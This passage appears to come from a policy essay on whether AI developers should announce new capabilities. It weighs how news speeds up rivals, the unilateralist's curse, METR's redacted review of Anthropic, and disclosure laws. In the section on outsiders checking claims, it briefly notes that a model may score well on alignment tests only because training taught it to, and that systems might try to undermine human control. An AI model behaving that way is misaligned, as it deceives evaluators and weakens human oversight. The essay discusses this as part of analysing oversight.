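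Some rivals can catch up only once costs fall, regardless of what was announced. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a drop due largely to better chips. A company with $2 million to spend could have afforded the training run in 2022 but not in 2020, no matter when it heard about GPT-3 or how impressed it was.

People also carry knowledge between companies. Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in the month that, by Cottier's estimate, GPT-3 finished training. Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, where they could build a similar model from experience. Catching up this way would look the same from outside as catching up because of an announcement.

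### Would rivals have got there anyway?

In all these cases, rivals would probably have reached the result eventually. Turc thought somebody would inevitably have built a model on GPT-3's scale, though she could not guess when. This objection to crediting the announcements is most convincing where several groups were already close, as with VP ≠ VNP. It is weaker where a rival was able to pursue the result but did not intend to, which may have been true of Google in 2020.

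People who worry about announcements can accept the objection, because their claim is about timing. If Cottier's central estimate is right, GPT-3 sped up two of the world's best-equipped laboratories by half a year. Losing that half-year could matter if safety researchers would have used it well, or if the leading laboratory needed it to finish its precautions.

Some people inside the companies have doubted that a difference of months matters much. An OpenAI employee told Toby Shevlane, whose Oxford doctoral thesis examines how AI researchers share their work, that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper partly out of concern about AGI, but that "it's months, it doesn't really count". Cottier estimates that about four months of the delay were avoidable, and he thinks the eventual news saved rivals about six months. If saving rivals six months was harmful, then OpenAI deserves some credit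 for holding the news back for four.

The time a rival saves this way does not simply add up over many announcements. Suppose a leader reaches a new milestone every year and a rival, hearing nothing, follows 12 months behind. If news of each success cuts that delay to six months, the rival reaches every milestone six months earlier, so after five milestones it is still six months ahead of its old schedule, not 30. The effect grows only if each early success helps with the next, for instance by bringing in revenue for more chips, or if the leader speeds up because its rival is closer.

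### Which records would settle it?

The most useful evidence would be the date a rival changed its plans. For the Soviet bomb, historians have a dated decree. For AI, the equivalent would be the dates of budget approvals, chip orders, staff transfers and a project's first code commits. If these cluster in the weeks after an announcement, the rival probably redirected effort because of the news. Publication dates are a poor substitute and are becoming less reliable. According to Slashdot, DeepMind has introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

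Dates of this kind would show only whether rivals redirected their effort. To find out whether a rival succeeded sooner, researchers would need to know when it had expected to succeed. Companies could ask staff for regular private forecasts and release them years later. If a team expected to reach a capability in 18 months, then heard that a competitor had it and got there in 10, the difference would roughly measure the time saved, though the team might have been too pessimistic.

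Researchers could test whether announcements speed up rivals by comparing how quickly rivals match announced and secret results. If they match secret results about as quickly, announcements contribute little. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and other companies have no doubt built models that outsiders never heard about. For the comparison to work, companies would have to disclose when they finished their unreleased models, and researchers would have to allow for leaks and for the likelihood that companies hide their most surprising results.

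Research by AI agents could make the question easier to answer, because every instruction to an agent leaves a timestamped record. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used on Navier–Stokes. An independent expert who could examine a complete log would be able to see when the agents first tried an external force and whether an employee had told them to.

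## When is it better to announce than to stay silent?

An announcement that speeds up rivals can still do more good than harm, because governments, safety researchers and the public hear it too. The case for announcing is strongest when the news would change what these groups do and they have no private way to learn it, and weakest when the main audience is investors.

A developer has to weigh the good an announcement might do against the chance that it speeds up rivals. Suppose an announcement has a one in three chance of bringing rivals forward by six months. That is two months on average, so announcing is worthwhile if the preparation it prompts does more good than delaying rivals by two months would. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, but announcing can be the better choice even if it does speed up rivals.

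### What does silence cost?

Publicity can push competitors toward safety work as well as toward a capability. Anthropic says it discloses some of its own failures partly to prompt other developers to check their systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Disclosure can also change opinions about policy. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) describes how faster progress and a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved led a number of researchers and industry leaders to believe that AI development should slow down soon. Fewer of them might have reached that view if companies had kept both secret.

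However, rivals can usually act sooner than governments. A company can move researchers to a new project within a week, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law. The incidents Cotra mentioned were also failures, which give a rival little to copy, so they are weak evidence that demonstrating an impressive new capability would make people equally cautious.

Announcing also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Cotra thinks this matters especially now because the science of how humans might lose control of AI is so young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system would try to undermine human control, and a model may score well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on the test. Auditors therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and Cotra argues that nobody can develop one while relying on opaque judgments.

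A company could reply that a few trusted evaluators can examine the evidence in private. That may be enough to check a particular figure, but it is less useful for building a science, because researchers who disagree need to argue over the same data.

Secrecy can also concentrate power. If outsiders don't know that a system exists, the company's executives alone decide how to use it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. But a company can tell a government or legislature in confidence, so concern about secrecy doesn't necessarily justify a public announcement. Publicity can also concentrate power by bringing the leading company more money and better recruits.

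Silence may also lead to a larger jump later. Suppose the computing power that rivals can afford quadruples every year. If they hear about a successful approach today, they can build a system four times larger next year and one 16 times larger the year after, and safety researchers can study the first before the second arrives. If they hear about it in two years, they can go straight to the system that is 16 times larger.

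But rivals would also build the largest system later, in year three instead of year two if they need a year to learn the approach. Safety researchers would lose the chance to study the smaller system in the meantime. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how much they need such systems to make progress. Silence might also make the jump in size smaller, because companies buy more chips partly in response to news of successes. The argument also assumes that rivals have plenty of spare computing power, as Jones thought they did in 2020. A rival that already uses all the computing power it can afford has no overhang to exploit.

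### Motives on both sides

A developer is badly placed to judge whether to announce a capability, because it profits from some announcements and loses from others. For example, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which could alarm regulators but attract investors. METR published the finding as Anthropic prepared for what could be the largest initial public offering ever, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

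Commercial and safety reasons for secrecy are just as hard to separate. When Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the material it had removed from METR's report, its head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, said in one sentence that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that this reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026, in a letter with the same title).

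Outsiders can look for behavior that one motive explains better than the other. A company that keeps quiet for safety reasons should be willing to inform people who are not competitors, and should hold back some news that would have been profitable. Anthropic's record on informing non-competitors is mixed, since it opened its data to METR but turned down the committee. As for giving up profit, it held back Claude in 2022 but now sells some of the most capable models available.

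Announcing restraint can also reveal a capability. On November 30, 2026, the MP David Reed asked ministers about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). News of a pause may encourage other companies to be careful. They also learn from it that Anthropic has a model it considers worth holding back, much as Flerov inferred from the missing physics papers that Western scientists had something to hide.

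### The unilateralist's curse

Careful, public-spirited developers can still announce too often if each decides alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyze situations where any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. The most optimistic member decides the outcome and is likely to be wrong.

Suppose five developers have the same capability, and announcing it would do more harm than good. Each judges the matter independently and has a 20 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an announcement is safe. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one announces is about 67 percent. In general, if there are N developers and each has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of an announcement is

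1 − (1 − p)^N.

With ten developers, the risk would be 89 percent. To bring the risk for a group of five back down to 20 percent, each developer would have to cut its own chance of error to about 4.4 percent.

In the paper's model, each member of a group estimates the value of acting, with some random error. A member is therefore most likely to mistake a harmful action for a good one when the harm is small compared with the usual size of the errors. The chance of this mistake is 20 percent when the harm is about 0.84 standard deviations of the error. Even in a group of five developers, all of them will probably recognize a plainly disastrous announcement.

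The errors also have to be independent. AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all five always agreed, the chance of a wrong announcement would be 20 percent, the same as for one. If they partly shared their views, the chance would be between 20 and 67 percent.

However, the model assumes that everyone acts for the common good and that it makes no difference who acts. Neither assumption fits AI companies, since the first to announce gets the credit. That would tend to raise each developer's chance of wrongly announcing.

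#### Who should get a vote?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which members of such a group hold back enough to cancel the bias. The simplest method is a majority vote. If the five developers voted, the mistake would win only if at least three of them made it, and the chance of that is about 6 percent. But to vote, they would have to tell one another about the capability, which may be the disclosure in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that members who cannot communicate could imagine how a vote would go.

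A developer could also require a margin of safety before announcing. In the paper's example of a four-member group, each member should act only if its estimate of the benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error, rather than just zero. This is because a member's decision matters only when everyone else has chosen to hold back, and their reluctance is evidence against acting. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every group. In AI, though, a developer often cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back or lack the capability.

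A stronger objection comes from history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought that doing so was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved the past, but they answer that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in earlier centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on their concession.

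The earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) has a section on power that bears more directly on AI companies. In its example, mafia bosses run a cartel that any of them could destroy by leaving, and society is better off if they find it hard to cooperate. By the same reasoning, five AI companies that agreed to keep quiet about a dangerous capability could be protecting the public from a race, or protecting themselves from regulation. The paper suggests that the people affected might deserve a vote, as well as those able to act, which in Ellsberg's case would have included the American public.

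The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's consent, because one mistaken party can block it. If five companies could safely agree to publish regular measurements of their progress, but each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking this harmful, the chance that at least one would block the agreement would again be 67 percent.

#### "They will find out anyway"

If one developer never announces and the other four behave as above, the chance that all four stay silent is only 41 percent. If an announcement would bring rivals forward by six months, the developer's silence delays them by about two and a half months on average. Leaks reduce this delay further, and OpenAI's response to the Navier–Stokes rumor shows that even an inaccurate leak can have this effect.

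The likelihood that news of a capability will get out anyway is a poor reason to announce it, though a common excuse. If governments and rivals will probably hear from somebody else, the announcement does less harm but also less good. An announcement that would do more harm than good still does, though the stakes are smaller. Because the developer's private reward for being first doesn't shrink, the more likely the news is to get out, the more a company's decision will tend to reflect its commercial interests, and the less reason there is to trust its assurances about the public interest.

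### What was lost from METR's assessment?

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the clearest recent case of a company withholding evidence because it might speed up others. Between August 12 and October 29, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the findings depended on the missing information.

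METR could share its main conclusions freely. White says Anthropic broadly agrees with them, including the claim that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research, an estimate METR considers very uncertain. But readers cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. METR says much of this evidence could support several interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the evidence pointed clearly one way, because another team might have reached a different answer.

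METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some omissions hard to describe without revealing the omitted information. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Wording can mislead readers even when nobody conceals a conclusion. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just under twofold and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised to act on early signs of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from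 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Companies had withheld less from some of METR's earlier work. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, the cuts covered longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist and some background on an interim report. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of them affected the conclusions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report already relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. One likely reason for the difference is that the later work examined why a company was progressing so fast, which largely means examining its methods. A test of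 what a model can do reveals little about how its developer built it.

The redactions hide those methods, but any rival can still read that a leading company has roughly doubled its rate of improvement, probably with AI's help. If rivals mainly lacked confidence that AI could speed up their research this much, METR's published conclusion may have given them most of what they needed. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish that conclusion makes sense if the company thought that the public needed to know or that its rivals already believed it.

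### How do companies show models they have not released?

AI companies often publicize what an unreleased model can do but differ in how much else they disclose. OpenAI has shared many figures, including the costs and running times for its mathematical results in 2026. Such details help outsiders judge how close this kind of research is to being routine, but they also help a rival plan its budget.

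Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. It attributed the gains it could identify in the model to human research and said that AI had not contributed significantly. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic as calling its interviews with the researchers its most direct evidence for this, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. Attributing the gains to human research was meant to reassure people who feared that AI was already improving itself. A rival could also find it encouraging, because it implied that the advances had not depended on AI help that the rival might lack.

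Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with unreleased models. OpenAI announced its result on July 19, after former medalists had graded its answers. Google DeepMind announced two days later, after the contest's own graders had confirmed its score. Waiting made its claim more credible, but such a short delay can hardly have affected how fast rivals moved.

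### What do safety frameworks and laws require?

AI companies' safety rules contain little about publicity. In the versions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025, the thresholds are based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or speed up AI research. None of them set a threshold for how far news of a capability might accelerate competitors, although OpenAI had commissioned forecasts of that effect before it released GPT-4.

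The frameworks cover both disclosure and rivals' behavior. Google DeepMind wrote that it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk to the public that it has not dealt with. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's release can therefore weaken another's precautions, but an announcement alone would not trigger OpenAI's rule.

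California's law SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They may remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. For models they use only internally, they must send summaries of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

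Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information.

Neither text has a category for news that might speed up rivals. Protection for trade secrets and commercial information covers methods well but fits less easily when the sensitive fact is that something works. Neither requires a company to tell the public about a capability it is still keeping to itself. Under both, some of the most important information goes to officials, which is close to what people worried about announcements would want.

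### Telling some people, or telling them later

A private briefing, which resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model, can give officials time to prepare without alerting every competitor. But companies can usually decline to give one. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, although the British government says the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before companies deploy them. Byrne's exchange with Anthropic will be another test. On December 4, the day he received the refusal, he asked for the unredacted METR report in confidence by December 11.

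Outside evaluators who work inside the company can see more than an official at a briefing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It presented this as an alternative to publishing information that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training, or that could help malicious people. Six METR employees now work in its offices, but Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The arrangement protects the public only if the evaluators can warn others and be believed without showing the proof.

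Delaying an announcement is useful when someone can use the time, for example to repair software before criminals learn that a model can break into it. Leaks make the delay shorter than planned. If rivals have a 10 percent chance of finding out each month, a company that plans to wait a year will keep its secret for only about seven months on average. The delay also needs an end date, because without one it is ordinary secrecy.

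Reporting a result without the method is already common, but it still reveals that the result is possible. A company worried about that would have to publish safety methods while keeping quiet about the impressive results that led to them. Most companies do the opposite, and few have a commercial reason to change.

A fixed reporting schedule would spare developers some difficult judgments about disclosure. If every large developer had to report its most capable internal model to the same officials each quarter, none could time the news to suit a share sale, and rivals could infer little from the existence of a report. The officials could then decide what the public needs to know. They would have their own motives, including national rivalry, and a government that learns what its companies can do may decide to race harder. Even so, there would be fewer chances for error than if five companies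 each decided separately.
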